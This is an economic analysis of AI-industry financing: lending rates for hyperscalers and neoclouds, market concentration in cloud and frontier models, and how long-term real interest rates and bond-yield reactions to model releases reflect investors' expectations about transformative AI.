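If lenders expected a government rescue, they would charge less interest, even if the rescue never came. Suppose a lender makes a one-year loan of $100 to a neocloud that has a 10% chance of defaulting, and would recover $40 after a default. If government bonds yield 5%, the lender has to charge about 12.2% to earn the same on average. If it thinks there is an even chance that the government would repay the full $100 after a default, it can charge 8.9%. Taxpayers would then bear part of the risk without receiving any of the interest. A data center expected to earn 10% a year would be worth building at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

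Lenders do not seem to be counting on a rescue for the weakest companies. If they were, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds would probably not yield 17.5%. The hyperscalers' low borrowing costs are weaker evidence of whether lenders expect a rescue, because the companies' profits already explain them. Vamvakidis and Wu want regulators to set capital requirements and concentration limits for banks' exposure to AI and private credit before the question of a rescue arises.

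## Financing costs and industry concentration

Lenders charge weak AI companies much more than strong ones, which could leave the industry with fewer companies. High fixed costs also encourage concentration, because larger companies can spread them across more customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 36% of its revenue on computing for training, research and its own use. A rival with a quarter of that revenue would have had to spend at least 144% of its revenue to match that amount.

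According to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2025 that AI developers have a structural tendency toward concentration because of economies of scale and scope in computing, data and talent. Economies of scope are savings from using the same resources for several products, as when one model both writes code and reviews contracts.

Data centers have high fixed costs too, so owners need to fill them quickly. When a customer leaves, a cloud company with thousands of others can usually find another user for the capacity, but a neocloud that depends on two or three customers may not be able to.

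### The same data center at three interest rates

Suppose three borrowers each finance a $10 billion data center entirely with debt. The first pays 5.2%, the yield on the five-year bonds Microsoft sold on October 29, according to *Microsoft Anleihe* (2026). The second pays about 7.25%, the rate on CoreWeave's next chip-backed loan, and the third pays 17.5%, the rate on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

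| Borrower | Interest rate | Interest in the first year | Yearly payment, including repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hyperscaler | 5.2% | $520 million | $1.89 billion |
| Neocloud, chip-backed loan | 7.25% | $725 million | $2.03 billion |
| Same neocloud, unsecured | 17.5% | $1.75 billion | $2.76 billion |

The last column assumes that the borrower repays $6.8 billion for computing hardware over five years and $3.2 billion for the building and power equipment over 15, at the same interest rate.

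With the chip-backed loan, the neocloud pays 39% more interest than the hyperscaler, but its yearly payment is only 7% higher because most of the payment goes toward replacing hardware. If the hyperscaler covers its payment by renting out 70% of its capacity, the neocloud can charge the same price and cover its own payment by renting out 75%. With unsecured debt, the neocloud would have to rent out 102% of its capacity, so it could not match the price.

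CoreWeave's next chip-backed loan could leave almost a tenth of the related spending uncovered. On a $10 billion project, the company would have to raise almost $1 billion from shareholders, customers or unsecured lenders. A neocloud that cannot raise this money cannot build, however low the interest rate on its secured loan. This seems to limit neoclouds more than the extra two percentage points they pay on secured loans.

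Some hyperscalers also pay more to borrow than others. Oracle pays 2.5 percentage points more than Microsoft on bonds due in 2046, which adds $250 million a year in interest for every $10 billion borrowed. Microsoft is one of only two listed US companies with the top rating from both Moody's and S&P, according to Smith, Mutua and Barbuscia, in *Microsoft's $25 billion blowout bond puts it in AI winners' circle*. Jack Janasiewicz of Natixis told them that the market was open "but not for everybody". Orders for Microsoft's October bonds peaked at 4.6 times the amount sold. In the same week, Oracle said it would add just $10 billion of gross debt through its fiscal year 2030.

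Strong credit would matter most in a downturn. A company that could still borrow at 5% or 6% might buy half-finished sites and used chips from neoclouds that could not refinance their debt, and gain a larger share of the industry than it could have won by competing on price.

### Four kinds of concentration

Cloud computing, frontier models, stock indexes and bond indexes can each be concentrated, and the four measures have not moved together.

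| Kind of concentration | Latest measure | Earlier measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Three largest companies have 61% of spending (third quarter of 2026) | 62% a year earlier |
| Frontier models | Three largest developers have 95% of companies' API spending (September 2026) | 88% a year earlier |
| Stock index | Ten largest companies make up 39% of the S&P 500 (November 2026) | 43% in July 2026, 36.4% in late 2024 |
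| Bond index | Hyperscalers make up about 3% of US investment-grade indexes (September 2026) | Lower, since they account for 8% of new dollar bonds in 2026 |

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

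**Cloud computing.** Amazon had 26% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their squared shares add up to about 1,290, compared with 1,410 a year earlier, when Amazon had 29%. Smaller companies add little to either total, so the market is below the US threshold and became slightly less concentrated. SpaceX reached 3%, and Anthropic and CoreWeave 2% each. However, these shares cover all cloud services, and AI accounts for only about a third of the market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). AI computing alone could be more or less concentrated.

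How concentrated the market for frontier models is depends on whether one measures spending or use. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) measures what companies pay to use models in their own software through an API. Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Those three shares alone give an HHI of about 4,070, up from 2,770. The exact shares should be treated with some caution because Menlo has invested in Anthropic and relied on a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers.

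Akimitsu puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for model usage at only about 1,150, because customers spread their usage across a dozen providers. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the HHI for paid access to language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Usage is a better guide than spending to whether customers have alternatives. But the market has become much more concentrated by spending, which is the better guide to who can afford to train the next model.

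Many customers already pay more than one AI developer. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, according to Big Technology, with 43.8% paying Anthropic and 40.6% paying OpenAI. Because those two shares total 84.4%, at least 28.5% of businesses, or about half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both. A company that already uses two developers can shift work between them fairly easily if prices rise.

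**Stock indexes.** The S&P 500 weights companies by the market value of their shares. finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026) puts the ten largest at 39% of the index on November 2. IPE describes a similar figure as a historic extreme, but Greenberg's *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (2026) reported a record 43% in July. In November the index did not yet include two of the most valuable AI companies, SpaceX, worth about $1.95 trillion, and Anthropic, worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

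**Bond indexes** weight companies by how much they have borrowed. The 3% in the table comes from Hargreaves Lansdown's *Hyperscaler bonds* (2026), which names Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as hyperscalers but not Oracle. That figure covers a much narrower category of debt than the estimates of 7% to 18%, which include all AI-related debt.

A company can be very large in the stock index and almost absent from the bond index, or the reverse. Microsoft was worth $3.8 trillion in November, but before October it had not sold bonds in the US investment-grade market since 2017. If investors lose confidence in a company that keeps borrowing, its weight in the stock index falls while its weight in the bond index rises. Neither index shows whether customers have a choice of suppliers. Even if the largest companies in the S&P 500 competed fiercely, a saver with an index fund would still depend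 heavily on all of them.

### Investments that tie rivals together

Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing, but all three have invested in Anthropic and rent computing capacity to it. Google also develops models that compete with Anthropic's, and Microsoft also has a stake in OpenAI. John Dinsdale of Synergy told TelecomTV that AI labs and neoclouds had become "both partners and competitors" of the cloud leaders.

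Such ties can weaken a company's reasons to compete. Suppose Google owns 10% of a developer and could take a customer from it. The customer would bring Google $100 million in profit. The developer would lose the same amount, which would cost Google $10 million through its shares. If the developer also stopped renting computing capacity from Google that earned Google $30 million, Google's net gain would be $60 million. Google would therefore offer the customer a smaller discount than a company with no ties to the developer would.

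A cloud company could also supply scarce chips to a developer it part-owns before supplying that developer's rivals, or learn about a rival's plans from the rival's orders. Anthropic's prospectus warns of a related problem with Broadcom, which both supplies and leases its chips. CNA quotes the prospectus as describing "potential conflicts of interest that are difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

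Investments by several rivals can also protect a developer. If Amazon raised its prices, Anthropic could place new orders with Google, Microsoft or SpaceX, though its minimum commitments would prevent it from moving much of its existing work.

### What competition authorities have done

In a January 2025 study, US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for developers to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about developers. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

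Akimitsu notes that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the market for foundation models in 2023 and treated computing power as a barrier to entry. The CMA decided in 2024 that Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, and decided the same about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in 2025. The European Commission also concluded in 2024 that it could not review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control.

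Merger rules are poorly suited to these partnerships. They mostly cover cases where one company gains control or material influence over another, but a supplier with a small stake and a ten-year contract can affect competition without either. Regulators can also apply the rules too early in a company's growth. The CMA could not investigate Amazon's deal with Anthropic partly because Anthropic's UK sales were too small, and Anthropic's worldwide revenue has since grown enormously.

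European regulators have therefore also examined the cloud market directly. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry recommended that the authority consider special obligations for Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether the two companies' cloud services should face the stricter rules of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the most powerful digital platforms.

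Akimitsu thinks the debate has focused on the wrong part of the industry. His estimates put the HHI at 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, 8,100 for advanced chip packaging and 10,000 for the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only one company makes. The main suppliers are outside the United States, so American antitrust law has little reach over them. Cheap borrowing cannot quickly increase the supply of these inputs, but it can help a rich company reserve them years ahead of its rivals.

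### Evidence against lasting concentration

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls about 13-fold a year. Answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. A new company can therefore offer the previous year's best abilities on a smaller budget.

Prices for the newest models have not followed the same path. Du grouped models by price and found that prices in the cheapest group halved about every 1.1 years, while prices in the most expensive group showed no clear trend. A new competitor can still bring prices down suddenly. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, cost $15 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In early 2025 DeepSeek offered a comparable model for 55 cents.

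Open-weight models add to this pressure. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that their share of US companies' usage rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Open models cost an average of 13 cents per million tokens, compared with 70 cents for closed ones, so 19% of usage comes to about 4% of spending. Spending figures therefore understate open models' importance to customers. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that businesses have found they do not need the most advanced model for most tasks.

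This competition comes mostly from China. Chinese models account for 89% of US companies' spending on open models, and Moonshot AI's Kimi alone accounts for 61%. If the US government restricted the use of Chinese models, or their developers stopped releasing them, much of the pressure on prices could disappear.

New companies have also reached the frontier with outside funding. Anthropic had very little revenue in 2023, but by 2026 it had overtaken Google in companies' API spending, even though Google's parent, Alphabet, can borrow far more cheaply. Cheap capital therefore did not determine which developer won customers. However, Amazon and Google helped finance Anthropic's rise, so it is not a clear case of an outsider beating the established companies. Dinsdale told Haranas that many newcomers to cloud computing would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

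The events of 2026 support Korinek and Vipra's view that only a few companies lead, but not that any one of them can stay ahead. The evidence for economies of scope is fairly strong. According to Menlo Ventures, yearly spending on AI developers' own coding tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion, or about 70% of the market for AI coding tools. But Du estimates that OpenAI's share of the model market fell from 65% to 34% in three years, and Anthropic still made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 despite its lead in spending. Cheap borrowing is likely to matter more among companies that rent out computing power, because customers can compare the price of similar chips more easily than the quality of different models.

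## What long-term real interest rates say about expected growth

Investors can finance data centers for years without expecting AGI, so their investment is weak evidence that they do expect it. Government bonds may be better evidence, because their price depends on how people expect to live in 10 or 30 years rather than on how well AI companies do. In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates would be far higher if investors expected transformative AI soon.

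The argument starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to die before then has even less. If many savers expected either outcome, they would lend less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Real rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to make humanity rich or to wipe it out.

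### From saving to an interest rate

Consider someone who can lend a dollar for a year at a real interest rate r. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they already spend. If a person spends C, they value an extra dollar in proportion to C^(−γ), where γ measures how quickly the value falls. With γ = 1, a person who spends twice as much cares half as much about the extra dollar. The lender is indifferent between spending the dollar now and lending it when

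1 = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × e^(−δ) × E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)]

Here ρ is impatience, the preference for having things sooner, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. E[…] is an average over everything that might happen to spending between this year (C₀) and next year (C₁). If growth in spending follows a bell curve with mean g and standard deviation σ, that average equals e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²). Taking logarithms then gives

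r ≈ ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + δ

The real rate equals impatience, plus γ times expected growth, minus a term for precaution, plus the risk of extinction. Precaution is subtracted because people who are unsure of their future income save more, which lowers the rate.

In the post's simplest example, impatience is 1%, γ is 1, and there is no uncertainty or extinction risk. The real rate is then 3% if the economy grows by 2% a year, and 31% if AI raises growth to 30%. A yearly extinction risk of 5% would add five percentage points to either rate.

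Precaution has very little effect on the rate in normal times. If growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points, precaution lowers the rate by only 0.02 points at γ = 1. With a standard deviation of 20 points, which might describe an economy facing either explosive growth or a collapse, it lowers the rate by two points at γ = 1 and by 18 points at γ = 3. But at γ = 3 each point of expected growth also raises the rate by three points.

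Share prices are a much less reliable signal. If dividends grow at a rate g forever, a share is worth its next dividend divided by r − g. With impatience of 1% and γ = 1, r − g is 1% whether growth is 2% or 30%, so the price is 100 times the dividend in both cases. With γ = 2, raising growth from 2% to 30% lowers the price from 33 times the dividend to about three times. Fear of extinction would also lower share prices, because extinction would make every share worthless, but it should raise interest rates just as hopes of growth do.

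### Evidence from bonds and forecasts

In 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. The US 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. To see what rates would look like if markets expected transformative AI, Chow and colleagues put forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra into their model. The forecasts gave it a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising to 4% a year from 2037. The model assumes that transformative AI has an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year and a 15% chance of causing extinction.

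With those forecasts, the 30-year real rate in the model is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible. The difference is more meaningful than the level because the model's 2.8% was well above the actual rate. The table shows how much other forecasts would add to the rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
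| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (roughly Cotra's forecast) | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The real interest rate in this model depends little on whether AI brings growth or extinction. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that AI causes extinction when it arrives from zero to 100%, the rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The paper that grew out of the post, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), tests whether real rates follow expected growth. It uses ten-year growth forecasts from surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. Chow and colleagues took real rates from inflation-linked bonds where a country had them. They also calculated real rates for a larger group of countries by subtracting forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. They adjusted both measures to remove the estimated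 risk of government default.

Countries and years with higher expected growth had higher real rates. Each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher on inflation-linked bonds and 0.2 points higher on the other measure. Comparing changes over time, which should remove some measurement error, gave an average of about 0.5 points. This figure is also an estimate of γ. At γ = 0.5, growth of 30% would mean a real rate of 16% instead of 31%, still far above any rate in the data.

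Earlier studies found a weak or negative relationship between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, report that the 2026 version of the paper still finds a positive relationship, and that the earlier work used shorter-term rates or other measures of expected inflation. Maturity matters because over a year or two causation can run from rates to growth, as when a central bank raises rates and slows the economy.

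The results establish the direction of the effect better than its size. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates. The forecasts also covered only ordinary growth rates, and nobody has observed how bond markets behave when investors expect 30% growth.

The evidence on extinction risk comes from studies of individuals. A new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, and people there then saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see. Extinction risk could have a larger effect, because a person who expects to die can still save for their children, but that is pointless if the children will die too.

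### How a small rise can hide a large probability

The price of a bond is an average over the futures investors consider possible. Take a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. In this example, real rates are normally 2%, but with probability p, growth takes off after ten years and real rates are 31% from then on. If interest compounds continuously, $100 due in t years at a rate r is worth 100 × e^(−rt) today.

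Without a takeoff, the bond is worth 100 × e^(−0.02 × 30), or $54.88. With a takeoff, it is worth 100 × e^(−0.02 × 10 − 0.31 × 20), or about 17 cents, because $100 would mean very little to people that rich. Investors who don't know which future is coming would pay

price = (1 − p) × $54.88 + p × $0.17

The yield over the 30 years is then −ln(price/100)/30.

| Chance of a takeoff after ten years | Price of the bond | 30-year real yield |
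|---|---|---|
| 0% | $54.88 | 2.0% |
| 10% | $49.41 | 2.4% |
| 20% | $43.94 | 2.7% |
| 50% | $27.52 | 4.3% |
| 80% | $11.11 | 7.3% |
| 100% | $0.17 | 21.3% |

Even a 50% chance of the fastest growth in history adds only 2.3 percentage points to the yield. The bond would be worth almost nothing today if the takeoff were certain, so its price is close to the normal price multiplied by the probability of no takeoff. The speed of growth in a takeoff therefore has little effect on the yield. If real rates rose to 16% after the takeoff instead of 31%, the yield at the same 50% chance would be 4.1% instead of 4.3%.

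A half-percentage-point rise in the 30-year yield could therefore reflect a 14% chance of a takeoff, and a one-point rise could reflect a 26% chance. Real yields often move that much for other reasons, so investors could hold such beliefs without anyone being able to tell.

Shorter-term bonds are better for detecting an early takeoff in growth. If growth had a 50% chance of taking off in five years and a 50% chance of never taking off, the ten-year real yield would be 6.8% and the 30-year yield only a little over 4%. The actual ten-year real yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. The large additions for short timelines in the post's table also depend on the assumption that the yearly chance of AI stays just as high after 2027 or 2032, which makes its arrival almost certain within 30 years.

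Real rates in 2022 were thus good evidence that investors did not think transformative AI was likely within a few years. They were much weaker evidence against investors assigning it a 10% or 20% chance of arriving in the 2030s.

### Whether investors would act on what they expect

Investors who expect transformative AI may be unable to profit from being right. A hedge fund could borrow bonds and sell them, then profit by buying them back at a lower price if real rates rose. If AI caused extinction without warning, other investors would not change their minds in time for the fund to profit. If AI brought abundance, the fund would profit when money mattered much less to its owners. The fund might also fail before then, because lenders can demand more collateral whenever prices move against it, as they did with Aschenbrenner's fund in July 2026.

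Chow and colleagues reply that investors can gain without waiting for the market to agree. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at zero interest expects to repay only $5 on average. They benefit by spending the money now, whether or not rates ever rise. The post also estimates that a bet on the Treasury market would earn about $1 trillion if long-term real rates rose by three percentage points. Professional investors would probably not ignore a profit that large, but the estimate counts only what they would earn if rates rose in time.

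Expected growth can raise interest rates even though most people cannot borrow against wealth they expect to have. No bank will lend a teacher $1 million because AI may make everyone rich by 2040, but the teacher can stop paying into a pension, and a wealthy family can sell bonds and spend the proceeds. People with large savings influence interest rates most, and they do not need a loan to save less. In one standard model where households cannot borrow, interest rates start lower but respond to growth just as strongly.

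Growth might also make people richer without making them value an extra dollar less. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only meant more of the same food and furniture, people would soon have enough. But if it also brought treatments that added 20 healthy years to a life, they might save heavily now to buy them later. The 2023 paper accepts that real rates could fail to rise if growth brings new goods, or if people judge their own spending by what others spend. Fear of extinction should raise rates in either case.

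Precautionary saving is a more serious complication if AI may leave some people worse off. Unlike the risk of extinction, which raises interest rates, the risk of a disaster that people would survive lowers them, because people save more to live on afterward. Losing a career to AI would be such a disaster for the worker, even in a booming economy.

Other forces can also move long-term real rates enough to hide the effect of AI. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, estimates that changes in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the neutral rate in advanced economies by about five percentage points over half a century. *r without g*, a 2025 essay, cites estimates that the amount of assets Americans wanted to hold grew by 415% of GDP between 1950 and 2024, while the supply of assets grew by only 31% of GDP. Aging, inequality and slower growth all made people want to save more.

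Chow and colleagues answer that 30% growth would outweigh such influences. That is true if investors are nearly certain of such growth. But in the example above, a 20% chance of a takeoff after ten years adds about 0.7 percentage points, roughly a seventh of the decline Rachel describes.

### Who saves before AI arrives

The basic formula treats everyone as one person with average prospects. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, drops that assumption and finds another reason for rates to rise. In this model, AI takes over people's work, and the earnings from that work go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth when AI is invented, so households compete to build wealth before then.

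Households therefore save more, whereas Chow and colleagues argue that they save less. The additional capital earns a lower return in ordinary production, but households accept this because owning capital will also bring them a share of AI's earnings. To attract lenders, borrowers have to offer an interest rate that matches both benefits combined. If capital earned 3% a year and the expected share of AI's earnings were worth another 9%, nobody would lend at less than 12%. In Maresca's main scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition for wealth.

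A later paper, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), reaches almost the opposite conclusion. The financial newsletter Blockworks points out that Maresca wrote both. In the later paper, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen because good news about AI moves wealth toward households that own risky assets such as shares. The households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less than before, so they want more bonds. The extra return that investors expect from shares over safe loans widens from 6 percentage points to more than 20.

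Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that the rich would dominate the bond market even if only a few people gained from AI, and that 30% growth would be impossible without benefits across the whole economy. The first point is weaker, because people who own most of the AI companies may hold few government bonds and have little effect on their price. If Maresca's later paper is right, real rates could be low even if markets were confident of AGI, so low rates are much weaker evidence against a belief in AGI than the 2023 post suggested.

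### Real yields of 3% in 2026

Real yields are no longer low. The US 30-year real yield was 2.75% on March 31, 2026, according to *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026). In August it reached about 3%, close to its highest level in 18 years and about 1.4 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022. If AI alone had caused that increase, the bond example would imply about a one-in-three chance of a takeoff after ten years.

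Halperin did not interpret the increase that way. He said in March that the yield was still within its historical range and far from what it would be if markets shared the expectations common in San Francisco. He also thought that interest rates would be a poor guide to a smaller acceleration, such as growth of 5% a year. His comments leave open whether markets expect AI to have an impressive but less than transformative effect.

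Higher long-term real interest rates have at least two possible explanations besides expected growth. One is competition for funds, since AI companies and governments are borrowing heavily at the same time and lenders can charge both more. Halperin said that borrowing for data centers was probably already pushing up interest rates. That could happen even if no lender expected AGI.

Government deficits give a rough idea of how large this effect might be. In 2026, companies had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, equal to about 2% of US GDP. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) cites a survey of research in which a lasting deficit of 1% of GDP raises long-run real yields by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points. A well-known 2009 estimate is about 0.25 points. If AI borrowing worked like a deficit, it would have added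 between 0.02 and 0.5 points to real yields. Government borrowing is larger and has been growing for longer. Since 2020, official projections of federal debt ten years ahead have risen by about 20% of GDP.

Monetary policy is the other explanation. When a central bank raises short-term rates to fight inflation, long-term yields also rise, because a 30-year yield partly reflects the short-term rates investors expect over those years. Halperin thought this was probably the main reason long-term real rates had risen by three to four percentage points since the pandemic. Central banks were tightening again by late 2026, but investors expect tightening to be temporary, so it should have little effect on the short-term rates they expect in the 2030s.

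### What moved the neutral rate

The neutral rate, or r*, excludes these temporary effects, so it is a better guide to expected growth. Economists cannot observe it and have to estimate it. Christensen and Rudebusch use four models of bond prices to estimate it as the average real short-term rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead. The models remove the term premium, the extra yield investors want for lending for longer, and some also correct for how easily inflation-linked bonds trade.

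All four estimates reached their lows in 2020 or 2021 and had risen by about one percentage point or more by September 2025. In February 2026, New York Fed economists similarly found that the neutral rate had risen by a little more than one point, too much to dismiss as statistical noise, as Christensen and Rudebusch report. The New York Fed also found that changes in how much investors value the safety of government bonds explained little of the rise.

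Christensen and Rudebusch then looked for the news that had caused it. They listed 52 dates with news about US taxes and spending, 26 dates on which leading developers released new AI models, and the Fed's policy meetings. For each date, they took the change in the neutral rate from the day before to the day after, then added up the changes for each kind of news.

| Days counted | Average change in the neutral rate since its low | Range across the four models |
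|---|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 points | +0.96 to +1.47 |
| Around fiscal news | +0.23 points | +0.17 to +0.34 |
| Around AI model releases | −0.28 points | −0.35 to −0.23 |
| Around Fed meetings | −0.23 points | −0.39 to −0.06 |

Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of the rise in the neutral rate, but the effect is not statistically significant. The neutral rate fell around AI releases and Fed meetings. If the windows around these events did not overlap, the remaining days would account for a rise of about 1.4 percentage points, which Christensen and Rudebusch call a puzzle.

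The study included Fed meetings partly because earlier research found that almost all of the decline in long-term Treasury yields between 1989 and 2021 occurred in the three days around those meetings. Investors may have used the Fed's statements to decide what other news meant for the long run. If they still did, the effect of AI or deficits might appear at Fed meetings instead of on the day of the news. But after 2020 the neutral rate fell around Fed meetings while rising overall, so delayed reactions at those meetings cannot explain why so little of the rise occurred around AI and fiscal news.

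The timing also counts against AI as the main cause of the rise in the neutral rate. Most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, and few investors were paying attention to generative AI before ChatGPT came out in late November 2022.

However, the study is a limited test of what investors expect from AI. It covers only model releases, and investors may learn more from a cloud company's quarterly sales or from seeing their own staff use the technology, neither of which fits neatly into a three-day window. The estimates also extend only ten years ahead, so they would miss a takeoff that investors expected in the late 2030s. The data end in September 2025, just as the hyperscalers' borrowing began to surge, so the study cannot explain why real yields rose in 2026.

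Its fiscal results do suggest one way government borrowing could have contributed. Fiscal news since 2020 added about 0.65 percentage points to the ordinary ten-year Treasury yield, far more than it added to the neutral rate. Investors may want a higher yield for holding so much government debt, even if they don't expect higher short-term rates in the long run. Part of a 3% yield on 30-year bonds could be compensation for holding that debt.

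### Disagreement about AI and the neutral rate

Central bankers disagree on whether AI should raise or lower the neutral rate. Fed governor Michael Barr said in February 2026 that companies would borrow to invest in AI and that households would save less because they expected higher wages. He had already raised his long-run estimate of the neutral rate slightly because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, and Stephen Miran argued the same when he was a Fed governor. Christensen and Rudebusch take Warsh and Miran's view to imply a lower neutral rate, because the Fed could keep rates down for some time without overheating the economy.

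Part of the disagreement is about timing. If AI lowers costs before households begin to count on higher incomes, inflation could fall before saving does. Barr's version also assumes that workers share in the gains. Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard, quoted by Reuters, finds that estimates of the neutral rate have closely followed the share of GDP that goes to wages. He thinks that either this share must recover or the talk of permanently higher bond yields is probably wrong. Workers spend more of their income than owners of capital do, so a shift toward profits would tend to increase saving. The correlation is suggestive at best, since both measures fell for decades while many other things changed. But it is consistent with Maresca's later paper, in which AI lowers interest rates if most savers expect to lose from it.

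The unexplained rise in the neutral rate may have little to do with the United States. Estimates have risen in many countries in the 2020s, so a purely American cause, such as US federal deficits, is less likely. Brookings' *What next for r\*?* (2025), a summary of Rachel's paper, lists deglobalization as a force that could push the rate up in the coming years, along with AI investment and government borrowing. In Rachel's model, the neutral rate rises quickly if Asian exporters and oil producers reduce their holdings of Western assets, because Western borrowers then have to find other lenders.

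## How bond yields move when AI models are released

Real yields depend on deficits, central banks and foreign savers as well as AI. Economists can try to isolate AI's effect with an event study, which measures how prices change around dates when investors learn something new about AI. If yields tend to move one way around AI news but not on other days, AI is probably one of the causes. Christensen and Rudebusch used this method to study the neutral rate, and Andrews and Farboodi have applied it most thoroughly to bond yields.

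Government bond prices are a clearer measure than share prices of how much investors value future money. Suppose investors expect a share to pay $100 in ten years and value a dollar at that date at 60 cents today, so the share costs $60. If its price rises to $66, they may now expect the company to pay $110, or they may value the future dollar at 66 cents. A Treasury bond that promises $100 in ten years pays the same amount regardless of which companies, if any, profit from AI, so its price can rise only for the second reason, as long as nobody doubts that the government will pay.

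### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 model release dates, from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2. Andrews and Farboodi chose the main models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI because these developers appeared most often near the top of a public ranking. They preferred model releases to quarterly results because a release is news about what AI can do rather than about one company's profits.

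The study covers yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, about six weeks each way. Treasury yields fell on average by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. A ten-basis-point fall raises the price of a ten-year bond with a single final payment by about 1%. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

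Windows this long overlap, so the main results come from a regression:

Δy(t) = Σ α(j) + ε(t)

Here Δy(t) is the change in a yield on day t, and ε(t) is the part of that change unrelated to the releases. The sum has one term for each release whose window includes that day, and j is the number of trading days since that release (negative if it is still to come). A day five trading days after one release and ten before another therefore counts toward both. Adding up the estimates of α across the window gives the total effect of a typical release. The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects of neighboring releases add up.

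### Good news and bad news about progress

Some releases impress investors and others disappoint them. To tell these apart, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a forecasting website where people predict when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, control a robot and do well on a set of knowledge tests. They counted a release as good news about progress if the median forecast moved to an earlier date around that release. By this measure, 17 releases were good news and 13 were bad news.

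They then checked whether chance could explain the movements in yields. In a permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per calendar year as the real releases, and counted how often yields moved as much as they did around the real releases. This test treats release dates as independent, although developers may rush to release a model in response to a rival's. In a time-shift test, they kept the release dates fixed and shifted the yield data backward and forward by up to 199 trading days. That test requires a lot of later data, so it uses only the 22 release dates before July 7, 2025.

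The table shows the probability of seeing changes as extreme as the observed ones if releases had no effect. The figures are corrected for the number of bonds in the study, since testing many bonds makes it more likely that one will show an extreme result by chance.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each side | Permutation, 30 days each side | Time shift, 15 days each side | Time shift, 30 days each side |
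|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Good news | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Bad news | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

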